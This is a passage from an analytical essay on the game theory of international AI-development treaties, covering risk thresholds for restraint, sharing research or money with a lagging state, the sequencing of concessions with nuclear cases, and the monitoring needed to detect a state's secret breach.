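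Unlike the RAND model, both models allow a leader to stop alone, because a state can reduce the danger by its own restraint. Abraham and colleagues assume that the full harm falls on everyone as soon as either country accelerates. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) draws a bleaker conclusion from a similar assumption. In its model, the winner and the loser suffer the same loss in a catastrophe, so the loss cancels out when a state compares going first with going second.

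*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) gives formulas for the prize value at which a race starts and the value at which going first breaks even. Suppose that development costs 1, the follower gets a fifth of the prize, the technology has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and each side loses 10 in a catastrophe. The race then starts once the prize is worth 2.1, although going first has a negative expected payoff until the prize is worth 4.7. If each side loses 100 in a catastrophe instead, the break-even value rises to 33, but the race still starts at 2.1.

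These bleak results seem most plausible when the lagging state is close behind and certain to continue, because the leader would then gain only a short delay by stopping. With a longer lead, the leader's own restraint can make it much safer. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) found that, under one set of assumptions, a one-year pause by the leader alone cut the simulated chance of catastrophe from 80 to 29 per cent, nearly as much as a mutual pause did.

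### Finding the thresholds

An example shows how to find the risk at which the leader would keep a treaty and the higher risk at which it would stop even if the lagging state did not. Suppose the benefit is worth 10 in total if nothing goes wrong. The table lists the leader's payoff first and the lagging state's second.

| | Lagging state holds back | Lagging state builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader holds back** | 6, 4 | 3, 7 |
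| **Leader builds** | 9, 1 | 7, 3 |

Each project that goes ahead has an independent chance *q* of causing a catastrophe that leaves both states with nothing. The leader gets 6 if both states keep the treaty and 7(1 − *q*)² if they race, so it prefers the treaty once *q* passes about 7 per cent. If it breaks the treaty while the lagging state complies, it gets 9(1 − *q*), so it will comply only if *q* is at least about 33 per cent. When *q* is between those two figures, the leader prefers a treaty to a race but would break the treaty if the lagging state kept it.

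The leader will stop even while the lagging state builds only if 3(1 − *q*) is at least 7(1 − *q*)², which requires *q* to be at least about 57 per cent. All these thresholds are lower if a catastrophe is worse than ending up with nothing.

| Decision | If a catastrophe leaves nothing | If it also costs each state 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader prefers a treaty to a race | 7% | 3% |
| Leader keeps the treaty if the lagging state does | 33% | 16% |
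| Lagging state keeps the treaty if the leader does | 43% | 18% |
| Leader stops even if the lagging state builds | 57% | 24% |

The treaty sustains itself only if the risk is high enough to keep both states in it. In the first column, the risk must be at least 43 per cent, because the lagging state gets only 4 from the treaty and has more to gain by overtaking the leader. A split of 5.6 to 4.4 would lower this threshold to about 38 per cent. Treaty designers can therefore lower the level of risk needed to sustain a treaty by giving more to whichever side is more tempted to break it.

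The example also reproduces the RAND result. If a second project added no danger to the first, the leader would compare 3(1 − *q*) with 7(1 − *q*), so it would never stop alone.

In an online discussion of a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed forecasts and plans for advanced AI, one commenter imagined a point at which the US and Chinese governments could each run superintelligent systems in secret. The commenter thought each government would need to be much more convinced of the danger to refrain from running them on its own than to keep a bilateral deal until then.

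### Going slightly past the limit

However frightened the two governments are, each may still gain by slightly exceeding any limit they agree on, because the one that does so gets much of the advantage while both share the danger.

Suppose that a small step past the limit is worth 0.3 to the leader, of which 0.2 comes at the lagging state's expense, and that it adds a 3 per cent chance of catastrophe. The leader would lose its share of 6 in a catastrophe, so the added risk lowers its expected payoff by 0.18, leaving a net gain of 0.12. The lagging state loses 0.32. More frightened governments might choose a lower limit, but the leader could gain just as much from the next step past that limit, in which case fear would not give it enough reason to comply.

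The RAND and May models contain no answer to this objection, because they give each state only two options. Fudenberg and Koh's answer is that a firm that falls behind races until it catches up. If the lagging state copies the leader's small step at once, each gains 0.3 and loses 0.2 to the other. The leader's net gain of 0.1 is less than its 0.18 loss from the added danger, so the step no longer benefits it.

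The lagging state would want to copy the leader's step once it has been taken, because the danger already exists by then and copying recovers some of the lost ground. This makes a threat to copy the step more credible than a threat to race forever. A small step is also less tempting to the leader if the danger rises sharply at the limit instead of gradually.

But the lagging state must notice the step soon enough and be able to copy it. If the leader is so far ahead that its rival cannot match the step, the leader keeps the full 0.12. Shared danger can thus deter a leader from a full race without help from the lagging state, but the lagging state's capability still matters for small breaches.

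### When the two states judge the danger differently

In all three models, both sides have the same estimate of the danger. Real governments may disagree, and each will act on its own estimate. In the first column of the thresholds table, a leader that puts the risk at 50 per cent would keep the treaty, but a lagging state that puts it at 20 per cent would break it.

The leader can try to persuade the lagging state with evidence, but the lagging state has reason to be suspicious, because the leader keeps its lead if it persuades its rival to stop. The lagging state may therefore want test results that its own scientists can reproduce.

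Even two frightened governments may race, because each doubts that the other is frightened. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies rivals that would both stop if they were sure of each other, but each thinks the other might be a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, there are equilibria in which both race and others in which both stop immediately. A government that dismissed the danger would look much like the type that never stops.

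Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, citing a 2023 poll in which 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain that year. Neither measures how much advantage a government would give up to avoid the danger.

### If the fear fades

Successful safety research may remove the reason for restraint. In the same example, suppose it lowers the risk from 45 to 30 per cent. At 45 per cent both states would keep the treaty, but at 30 per cent each would gain by building while the other held back. If only the leader built, the lagging state's expected payoff would fall from 4 under the treaty to 0.7.

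In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the effect of the research depends on what it achieves. If it makes the safety line rise at 80 per cent of full speed instead of 50, restraint becomes easier to sustain, because keeping to the line means giving up less growth. The two cutoffs fall from about 5 and 10 per cent to 2 and 4. If the research instead makes systems beyond the line less dangerous, cutting the yearly risk from 8 to 4 per cent while the line rises as slowly as before, lasting restraint is no longer an equilibrium.

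Faster safety progress can help a treaty if the treaty's limit rises as both sides come to accept more systems as safe. A fixed limit would forbid more and more systems that neither side feared any longer, and the leader would give up more each year by keeping to it.

In Kapelko's formulas, raising the chance that the technology is safe from 80 to 95 per cent lowers the prize value at which the race starts from 2.1 to 1.8. The break-even value falls further, from 4.7 to 2.0, so the race begins sooner but is much less likely to be a losing bet.

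A treaty can survive even if both sides expect the fear to fade, because when the danger is high enough, building is a bad choice today whatever happens later. An expected end to payments, by contrast, can make a treaty collapse from the start. The lagging state still has to consider its position when restraint ends. If the leader uses the pause to collect chips that the treaty does not restrict, the lagging state may decide to race before the fear has gone.

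The leader might also solve the safety problem in secret. If it learned how to cut the risk from its own project to 10 per cent, building would be worth 8.1 to it, compared with 6 under the treaty. A lagging state that still put the risk at 45 per cent would see no reason to expect a breach, and counting the leader's chips would not reveal the change. A duty to share safety research would help keep the two states' estimates of the risk close, though it could also end both states' fear of building at once.

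## Choosing what the leader hands over, and in what order

A leader can offer the lagging state money, access to its AI systems, or the research behind them in exchange for restraint. Each affects the gap between the two states differently, and so affects how long the leader will find the exchange worthwhile.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) compares three things a leader could share. It focuses mainly on poorer countries, but most of its points also apply to a rival. Money is the most flexible, because the recipient can spend it on AI or on anything else. Access, for example through an interface to a model running on the leader's own computers, lets the leader limit how its partner uses the system. Research results and training methods help the recipient build its own systems, but they may bring it close enough to the leader to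 make racing attractive.

| Payment | What the lagging state keeps if the leader stops | Likely effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Whatever it has saved or invested | Widens, unless the money pays for research |
| Access to the leader's systems | Almost nothing | Widens, unless the systems speed up its own research |
| Research results | Everything it has received | Holds steady or narrows |

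A lagging state that relies on the leader's systems has a strong reason to comply, because the leader can cut it off at any time. The leader has no such reason, and Dennis and colleagues warn that it could threaten to withdraw access to force new policies on its partner, which would in effect renegotiate the treaty.

Promises of money have a poor record too. Dennis and colleagues note that in 2023 only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid. They also discuss the Windfall Clause, a proposal that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. OpenAI adopted something similar when it capped its investors' returns, but by early 2025 the press was reporting that it planned to drop the cap to attract investment. The expected cost of such a promise is small while the windfall is remote and grows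 as it gets closer.

### A deal that shares one discovery at a time

Stafford and Trager's model, some of whose results came up earlier, explains why research can be a better payment than money.

Two states start with different numbers of discoveries. In each period, each state decides whether to do research. Research lowers its payoff by 1, sometimes produces a discovery, and can cause an accident that harms both states. The state with more discoveries then decides how many to share.

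Each new discovery at the frontier has the same chance of producing transformative AI, a breakthrough that permanently changes the strategic situation. The winner then gains a fixed amount in every later period, the loser suffers a fixed loss, and neither has any further choices to make. A state that alone has an ordinary discovery gets its full benefit each period. If both states have it, they split the benefit equally.

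Under the deal, the lagging state does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older discovery, so a leader that starts two ahead stays two ahead. If the leader fails to share, or the lagging state does any research, both go back to racing permanently.

The leader is then certain to reach the breakthrough first. The lagging state receives a growing stock of technology without paying for research, and both face fewer accidents because only one of them is trying out new technology. The leader has also tested what it shares, so the lagging state can avoid the leader's mistakes.

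The leader does not share the last discovery and has no obligations after the breakthrough. The deal avoids the hardest form of the commitment problem because the leader hands over what it promised while the lagging state can still respond. It does not protect the lagging state from what a dominant leader might do later, a danger the model includes only as the loser's fixed loss.

### Why the gap must be neither too small nor too large

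In the example where only a gap of two discoveries works, a state that does research has a 40 per cent chance of a discovery each period, and one new discovery in ten is the breakthrough. An ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 a period to a state that has it alone. Accidents from one state's research reduce each state's payoff by an average of 0.25 a period. The winner gains 1 a period, the loser loses 4, and the discount factor is 0.95.

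If the two states race, the lagging state wins about 35 per cent of the time when it starts one discovery behind, 24 per cent when it starts two behind and 17 per cent when it starts three behind. The table shows the total value of each choice, on top of what the states already earn from the discoveries they hold.

| Gap | Lagging state keeps the deal | Lagging state races | Leader shares | Leader withholds |
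|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 26.8 | 23.7 |
| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 26.8 | 26.0 |
| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 26.8 | 27.3 |

The deal is worth the same at every gap because it keeps the gap fixed, but the value of racing changes with the gap. A lagging state one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give up the race, and a leader three discoveries ahead has too little to fear from racing to accept the deal. The lagging state's values are mostly negative because it expects to end up with the loser's loss of 4 per period.

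Which gaps work depends on how bad losing would be. If the loss is only 1 per period, no gap works, because withholding is worth 27.9 even to a leader just one ahead. If the loss rises from 4 to 6, a gap of two no longer satisfies the lagging state, and only a gap of three works. A treaty signed at a gap of two could therefore fail later just because both governments came to believe that losing would be worse than they had thought.

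Fear of its partner's accidents also makes the leader more willing to share. If the expected harm from one state's research rises from 0.25 to 0.45 a period, the leader prefers to share no matter how far ahead it is, because sharing keeps its partner from starting a second, accident-prone programme. Fear of the technology can then support payments as well as limits on development.

Stafford and Trager find that the outcome changes with the value of ordinary discoveries. If these are worth little, a lagging state that is far enough behind gives up on its own, and the leader need not offer it anything. If they are worth too much, no deal holds, whatever the gap between the two states, because each side gains more by breaking it. In between, a deal can hold for some gaps. This last result rests partly on numerical calculation, so it shows that such gaps exist but not how often real rivals would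 have one.

### When money fails and when it does better

If the leader pays with money, it keeps making discoveries while its partner makes none. In the example, the leader takes seven or eight periods on average to make three more discoveries. A lagging state that started two behind is then five behind, and its chance of winning a race has fallen from 24 to 8 per cent. The leader becomes less willing to pay as that threat weakens.

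Whether the payments stop altogether depends on what a lagging state that is far behind would do without them. In the example, it would go back to research even with no hope of winning. Each discovery would bring it 0.45 a period forever, which is worth 8.55. A 40 per cent chance of a discovery is therefore worth 3.42, more than the 1.25 it would lose by doing the research, including losses from its own accidents. If discoveries were worth less than about 0.33 instead of 0.9, it would give up once it was far enough behind. A leader that got that far ahead could stop paying without starting a race. The lagging state would foresee this and start racing earlier, which could unravel the deal.

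Sharing technology works where paying money fails mainly when discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is far off. Rapid discovery makes it easy to predict when the payments will stop, which weakens a deal that relies on them, but it doesn't weaken a deal that keeps the technological gap between the two nations fixed.

In other cases only money works. Shared research keeps a lagging state as close to the leader as before, while a state paid in cash falls further behind each year, so a change of government or a lucky discovery is less likely to tempt it back into the race. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) warn in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that when the rivals are highly hostile and the lagging state is nearly level, it may use a risky technology before learning how to make it safe, in the hope of an advantage. A leader that shares too much research could therefore make the race more dangerous.

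A leader could also combine the two, sharing enough research to keep its partner's threat credible and paying the rest of what it owes in money. The shared research would then give the leader a reason to keep paying, because if it stopped, it would still face a capable rival.

A treaty also has to define what counts as a discovery. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule. A rule based on dates would hold the time lag constant, but not the gap in capability if progress speeds up. *Agreements Have a Clock* distinguishes two measures that a date rule could confuse: the calendar lag, which is the time since the leader was where its rival is now, and the catch-up time, which is how long the leader could stop and still be ahead. The catch-up time may be much shorter, because a rival that already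 has the leader's methods does not have to rediscover them.

### Sharing when one side cannot watch the other

Either side may be able to break a sharing deal in secret. In one version of Stafford and Trager's model, the lagging state can do research that the leader cannot see. If this research goes well, the lagging state may reach the breakthrough first. If it goes badly, the lagging state still receives the leader's discoveries and falls no further behind. But it can make little use of its secret discoveries until it is ready to race openly, and an accident would reveal the research.

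The leader refuses the deal when the model's parameters make cheating worthwhile. With other parameters, the deal holds without inspection. This happens, for instance, when the breakthrough is many periods away or accidents are likely or very harmful, because a small chance of winning then doesn't justify the expense of secret research.

In another version, the leader can hide its discoveries. The lagging state then can't count new discoveries and demand an old one for each, so the leader instead shares one old discovery at fixed intervals. The gap between them therefore varies with the leader's luck. With the earlier figures, a leader two ahead that owes a discovery every three periods would hand over its whole lead if it made no discoveries in the first six periods, which has about a 5 per cent chance. When the next discovery fell due, the leader would probably have little or nothing to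 share, and its partner could not tell whether it was unlucky or cheating.

A deal on a fixed schedule can therefore collapse even if neither side cheats. Stafford and Trager still find cases where both sides prefer it to racing, as long as discoveries are neither too frequent nor too rare, their value is moderate and the breakthrough is a long way off. In each version, only one side's conduct is hidden, whereas a real treaty would probably have to cope with secrecy on both sides.

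### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a test

Stafford and Trager test their argument on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and the treaty promised them civilian nuclear technology. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy had warned that many more states might soon have the bomb. About 40 countries have since become capable of building one, but only nine have done so.

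By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons to other states, but their original plan did not include the bargain. Many governments objected to a permanent division between countries with the weapons and countries without them. American intelligence had estimated in 1958 that several of these countries could build a bomb within a decade, so the superpowers needed their signatures and added the bargain to the text.

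Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections, which must not hamper their economic or technological development. Article IV commits all parties to help each other exchange equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

The political scientist Dane Swango disputes that this was a trade. In a 2014 article that Stafford and Trager discuss, he argues that the United States did not consider itself committed to helping states that renounced the bomb, and that it also shared nuclear technology with some states outside the treaty. By contrast, *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Obligation to Transfer Peaceful Nuclear Energy Technology* (Grae 1995) treats transfers under the treaty as a legal duty.

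Stafford and Trager reply that other states would not have accepted the treaty without the promise of help. Swango himself records that neutral states and American and Soviet allies said they could not join without something in return. Both accounts could be true, since the weaker states may have signed for a benefit that the stronger ones never felt bound to provide. Article IV sets no amounts, dates or penalties, so it would be hard to show that a supplier had broken it.

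Nuclear aid has done more to hold recipients to the bargain than to hold suppliers to it. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Rebecca Davis Gibbons finds that most major suppliers then made aid conditional on joining non-proliferation agreements, and that some states joined to get it.

The aid itself may have helped some weapons programmes. Stafford and Trager cite studies by Matthew Kroenig, by Matthew Fuhrmann, and by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow that link various kinds of nuclear assistance to a greater likelihood of pursuing or acquiring the bomb. Fuhrmann also found that joining the treaty made a state less likely to start a weapons programme. A state that already wants a bomb may seek out civilian help, so the link doesn't prove that the aid caused the weapons, but it still gives a leader reason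 to choose carefully which discoveries to share.

The treaty also fits the idea of a workable gap only loosely. Stafford and Trager argue that the superpowers made concessions because some states were close to building a bomb, and that most of the others joined because they were not too close. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never signed, fit the prediction that a lagging state near its goal will refuse. West Germany and Japan fit less well. Both joined despite being technically advanced, but they also had American protection, which the model leaves out. The model also has only two states, while the treaty has nearly 200 parties.

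Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, accepts that the non-proliferation system has failed to stop several countries from getting nuclear weapons, but he still calls it "one of the last points of stability that we have" (The Economist, *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction*).

### Why small steps help, and why the last one is weak

Whatever the two sides exchange, one of them usually has to go first. Suppose each has something that it values at 1 and the other values at 1.5. If one state hands over everything at once, the other can gain 1 by keeping its own part. If they take turns and exchange in ten equal steps, neither can gain more than 0.1 by stopping, and a state that stops early loses the benefits of the remaining steps.

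The last step is the weakest because the state that takes it has already received everything and would save 0.1 by stopping. If both sides foresee this, the exchange may never start. The last step is safe only if the state would lose at least 0.1 in some other way by skipping it, such as through lost trade, a damaged reputation or forfeited collateral. If it would lose only 0.05, the exchange needs at least 20 steps instead of ten.

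When the gap is widening, the leader should probably complete its part of the exchange first and leave the last step to the lagging state. The leader has less to fear from its partner each year, so it is more likely to skip a final step. The lagging state is less likely to do so because it will still want things from the leader after the exchange. The steps also have to be quick, because a longer exchange gives the gap more time to widen.

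Spreading a payment over time helps for similar reasons. *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (Schwarz and Sonin, 2004) studies an aggressor that threatens a weaker state with war unless it pays. Suppose a war is worth 2 to the aggressor. If the weaker state pays 2 at once, the aggressor can take the money and make the same threat the next day. But if the weaker state pays 0.2 every year and the discount factor is 0.9, the payments still to come are always worth 2, and the aggressor would lose them by attacking.

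Schwarz and Sonin find that a stream of payments can keep the peace even if the payments themselves shift the balance of power. This requires that each extra unit of payment is worth as much to a state as the last. If the states are averse to risk, there may be no such agreement. In a technology treaty the payments usually go the other way, from the stronger state to the weaker, but a stream has the same advantage, because a lagging state that has received everything in advance can go back to racing.

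Some steps cannot be undone. Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, analyse two players who can each raise their level of cooperation but never lower it, so a player can punish its partner only by not raising its own level further. In the best equilibrium, cooperation grows gradually. When payoffs change smoothly, it never reaches the level that would be best for both players, however patient they are.

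Two states that disarm in permanent steps should expect to stop somewhat short of the ideal, because the last steps gain each side very little. Suppose that if both took one more step, each would lose 0.95 and gain 1, so both should take it. But if the gain comes only in the next period, and each state values it at 0.9 times as much, it is worth 0.9 today. That is less than the loss, so neither moves. A treaty that requires the last few per cent of disarmament may therefore require the part least likely to happen.

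### Reversible concessions before irreversible ones

A state risks less by making a concession it can reverse. Suppose the lagging state from the earlier example, with a fallback value of 2, would get 2.5 from a deal if the leader keeps its word. In return, it could freeze its programme, which would leave it with 1.9 if the leader reneged, or dismantle it, which would leave it with 0.5. It will accept the freeze if it thinks the chance of being cheated is below 83 per cent, but it will agree to dismantle only if it thinks that chance is below 25 per cent.

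For the same reason, the leader finds a freeze less reassuring. Reversible steps suit the early stages, when neither side has much reason to trust the other. Irreversible steps should come later, in small matched pairs, so that neither side gives up something permanent in return for something the other can withdraw. The Iran nuclear deal had this flaw because Iran shipped out its uranium in return for sanctions relief that a US president could cancel.

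A freeze may be less reversible than it looks if the technology is moving fast. A state that stops AI research for three years can hire its engineers back, but if the leader has kept going, that state is now much less likely to win the race. If the leader shares its research during the freeze, or stops as well, the lagging state can still change its mind.

### North Korea's freeze of 1994

The Agreed Framework, which the United States and North Korea signed in October 1994, followed this order more closely than most agreements. North Korea had a small reactor at Yongbyon and two larger ones under construction. In the spring of 1994 it had unloaded about 8,000 spent fuel rods, which contained enough plutonium for perhaps five bombs. The United States considered attacking the site before former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and reopened negotiations.

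North Korea agreed to stop its nuclear work in return for fuel oil and two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making weapons material. The United States, South Korea and Japan set up an organisation to build them, and South Korea was to pay most of the cost.

| Stage | North Korea's part | The other side's part | Position when the deal collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1994 | Freeze the reactors and the plutonium plant under inspection | Supply oil, rising to 500,000 tonnes a year | Under way, though the oil often arrived late |
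| Before key nuclear parts arrive | Satisfy inspectors about its past plutonium production | Finish much of the building work on the first new reactor | Not reached |
| As the parts arrive | Send the spent fuel abroad | Deliver the parts and finish the first reactor | Not reached |
| Until the second reactor is finished | Dismantle the old plants | Finish the second reactor | Not reached |

The plan also addressed the risk that North Korea would break the deal after the final handover. The new reactors would probably have needed imported fuel, so North Korea would still have had something to lose after they were built.

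But North Korea received too little in the middle stages of the deal. For eight years it kept its plutonium program frozen in return for little more than oil and the promise of reactors. The target date for the reactors was 2003, but the builders did not pour the first concrete until August 2002. The Republican Party, many of whose members disliked the deal, won control of Congress within weeks of the signing, and the United States did not substantially ease its trade sanctions until 2000.

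Meanwhile, North Korea sought a second route to the bomb by enriching uranium, with help from the network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. In October 2002 American officials confronted it with evidence and said it had admitted having a programme, which it later denied. The oil shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

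Critics and defenders of the Agreed Framework still disagree about who broke it first. It committed North Korea to carrying out a 1992 agreement with South Korea that banned enrichment, though its text did not mention enrichment directly. Critics regard North Korea's secret enrichment programme as plain cheating. Defenders say the United States had already fallen behind on the reactors and on normalising relations, and that it gave up a working freeze on plutonium because of an enrichment programme that was still years from producing a bomb.

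The freeze held for eight years under inspection. It stopped work on two larger reactors that might eventually have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year, and they decayed so badly that North Korea never finished them. But the sequence had allowed the fuel rods to stay in North Korea, and in 2003 the country said it had extracted their plutonium.

Removing the rods at the start would have been stricter, but North Korea might well have refused to sign. Smaller exchanges along the way, such as shipping a batch of rods abroad for each stage of construction, would have been more practical. Both sides would then have had less to recover when the deal collapsed, and perhaps more reason to save it.

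### Ukraine and Libya gave up their capabilities first

When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads were left in Ukraine. Under a January 1994 agreement, Ukraine sent them to Russia in stages, and Russia was to supply fuel for Ukrainian power stations in return. In the first ten months, Ukraine was to send at least 200 warheads and Russia was to send 100 tonnes of fuel. The last warheads left in 1996.

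The matched steps in the exchange worked, but the promise with no matching step failed. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. The memorandum set no penalty for a breach, and by then Ukraine had nothing left to withhold.

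Analysts disagree about what Ukraine gave up. Moscow controlled the missiles' launch codes, so Ukraine never had a deterrent it could use immediately. Some analysts think its engineers could eventually have taken control of the warheads, while others stress the cost of doing so, the warheads' limited life and the isolation Ukraine would have faced. Ukraine may have given up only a chance of becoming a nuclear power.

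Libya handed over its programme even faster. In December 2003 its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, agreed to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and within weeks American aircraft were carrying away equipment and bomb designs. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. In 2011 NATO intervened from the air in a Libyan uprising, and rebels killed Gaddafi that October. North Korea's government had already said that Libya's disarmament showed what happens to states that give up their weapons.

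Libya's case is weaker evidence than North Korea claimed. Much of Libya's nuclear equipment was still in boxes, so the country was probably years from having a weapon, and it had kept some chemical agents. The Western powers also provided the sanctions relief they had offered, and they attacked because of an uprising that nobody had foreseen in 2003. But Gaddafi had given up a capability that would have taken years to rebuild in return for good relations that other governments could end in weeks.

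## Detecting a breach while there is still time to answer it

A state that freezes its AI research instead of dismantling it can restart in secret, and the other side has to detect the restart early enough to respond. How early depends on how fast the cheating state could advance. That speed may rise while a treaty is in force, even if both sides have stopped their research. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out the consequences in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a working paper of November 2026.

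In Gan's model, a leader and a lagging state both stop work on more capable AI but continue their safety research. If the lagging state secretly resumes at full speed, the leader's response window is the time the lagging state needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. If catching up takes 12 months and restarting takes two, the leader has to discover the breach within ten months.

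Catch-up time can be longer or shorter than the lag between the two states. The lagging state advances by doing its own research and by copying the leader. Copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it is fast at first and slow near the end, when the lagging state relies mostly on its own research. If both speeds are constant, the catch-up time is the lag multiplied by *(1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u*, where *u* is the ratio of copying to own research when the leader stops. A lagging state that gets 80 per cent of its progress from copying has a *u* of 4, so it needs about 12 months to make up a six-month lag.

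A lagging state with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months to make up the same lag without copying anything, because both states have more chips than the leader had when it made that progress.

### How much monitoring deters a breach

Gan measures monitoring by its intensity, *m*, the average number of discoveries it would produce per month during a breach. If the response window is *w* months, the chance of a discovery in time is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). With an intensity of 0.05 and a window of 12 months, the chance is 45 per cent.

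Whether that is enough depends on what each state stands to gain. In the main example, each state values survival at 1 and control over the strategic outcome at 4, and it expects half of that control if both comply or both race. Developing AI reduces a state's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do.

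| Outcome for a state | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It breaks the treaty and its rival does not answer | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

A state that discovers a breach in time will restart its own programme, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. The threat to respond is therefore credible. The cheat gets 3.2 if it escapes discovery and 1.0 if it does not, so compliance pays at least as well once the chance of discovery reaches 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32 per cent. In terms of monitoring, the condition is

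*m ≥ ξ / w*, where *ξ = ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] = 0.383*.

With a window of 12 months, the required intensity is about 0.032, so a breach would go undiscovered for 31 months on average. Monitoring this slow can still deter a breach, because a cheating state risks losing the treaty's whole benefit for a modest gain. But if a state did attempt a breach, it would succeed two times out of three.

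Monitoring costs each state 27 per unit of intensity, and neither will spend more than the 1.5 it gains from the treaty over a race, so the highest intensity both will accept is 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056. In this example, that is enough to deter a breach, but a breach with a 12-month window would still succeed about half the time. Reducing its chance of success to 10 per cent would cost each state 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the treaty.

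The two limits meet at a window of 0.383 / 0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If there is any less time to respond, enough monitoring to deter a breach would cost more than the treaty is worth.

### Why the same gap needs more monitoring later

Gan assumes that both states keep adding chips during the pause, so computing power doubles every six months. Quadrupling computing power only doubles the pace of research, so the pace a state could reach doubles every year. A lagging state that starts cheating later therefore begins from the same position but moves faster.

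| Month of the pause | Catch-up time, in months | Average months to discovery that still deter | Cost of monitoring | What compliance is worth after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 27 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

If the leader can restart immediately, the response window equals the catch-up time. It reaches the critical length of 6.89 months at month 18.9. Until then, both states prefer the monitored treaty to a race, which is worth 1.0. At month 24, monitors could still deter a breach, but neither state would pay for them.

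An inspector who compared the two countries' AI models would see no change over those two years, because the gap between the models stays fixed. But the lagging state's bargaining power grows, because by the end it could close that gap in half the time. A fixed inspection standard doesn't account for this faster catch-up either. Inspectors who would need ten months to find a breach are quick enough at the start of the pause, but a year later the lagging state could overtake the leader in under nine months.

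Even with the model's own numbers, 18.9 months may be too late. Gan examines each review date separately and treats the value of compliance as fixed. If both governments could foresee a collapse in month 19, complying in month 12 would be worth less than 2.5, and the unravelling described earlier could begin.

### What moves the date

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the treaty holds |
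|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both states do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The lagging state owes 41 per cent of its initial progress to copying, not 81 | 2.5 |
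| The lagging state has the leader's computing power and copies nothing | Never holds |
| The leader expects 55 per cent of control in a race | 10.8 |

The example can cover only breaches that begin by month 31.8, because the 36-month pause would end before a later breach could succeed.

Each month of delay in restarting shortens the treaty by about four months. A state that kept a research team and a tested restart plan ready would gain time without extra inspections, though its rival might mistake those preparations for a breach.

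Rivals with similar computing power have less time to answer a breach because research done at home does not slow down near the end as copying does. Deterring a lagging state that has as much computing power as the leader takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Halving the cost of monitoring would lower the critical window to 3.45 months, which is short enough for a treaty with such a rival to start. Compensating the lagging state with research, as in Stafford and Trager's deal, may therefore shorten the time available to answer a breach.

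Verified safety research prolongs the treaty by making compliance more valuable. Gan assumes that the lagging state matches the leader's safety work while both comply, which lowers the chance of catastrophe under the treaty from 10 to 6.8 per cent. This raises the value of compliance to 2.6 and shortens the critical window to 5.4 months.

That result holds only if the lagging state returns to its own weaker safety programme when the treaty collapses. If both states kept what they had learned, a breach and a race would become safer too. Suppose the research cut all three risks by the same 32 per cent. By the formulas above, a race would be worth about 1.4 and an unanswered breach about 3.5, and the critical window would rise to 12.6 months. The treaty would then fail on the first day. In this model, safety research helps only if it makes the treaty safer by more than it does the alternatives.

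### When the leader is the one that cheats

The dates so far come from the lagging state's opportunity to cheat. When the gap between two states is widening, a breach by the leader is the greater worry, and the model's treatment of it is its weakest part. The lagging state has to discover that the leader has resumed work and respond before the leader's new advantage becomes decisive. Gan does not derive how long that would take, but assumes in the main example that the lagging state has 12 months at every point in the pause.

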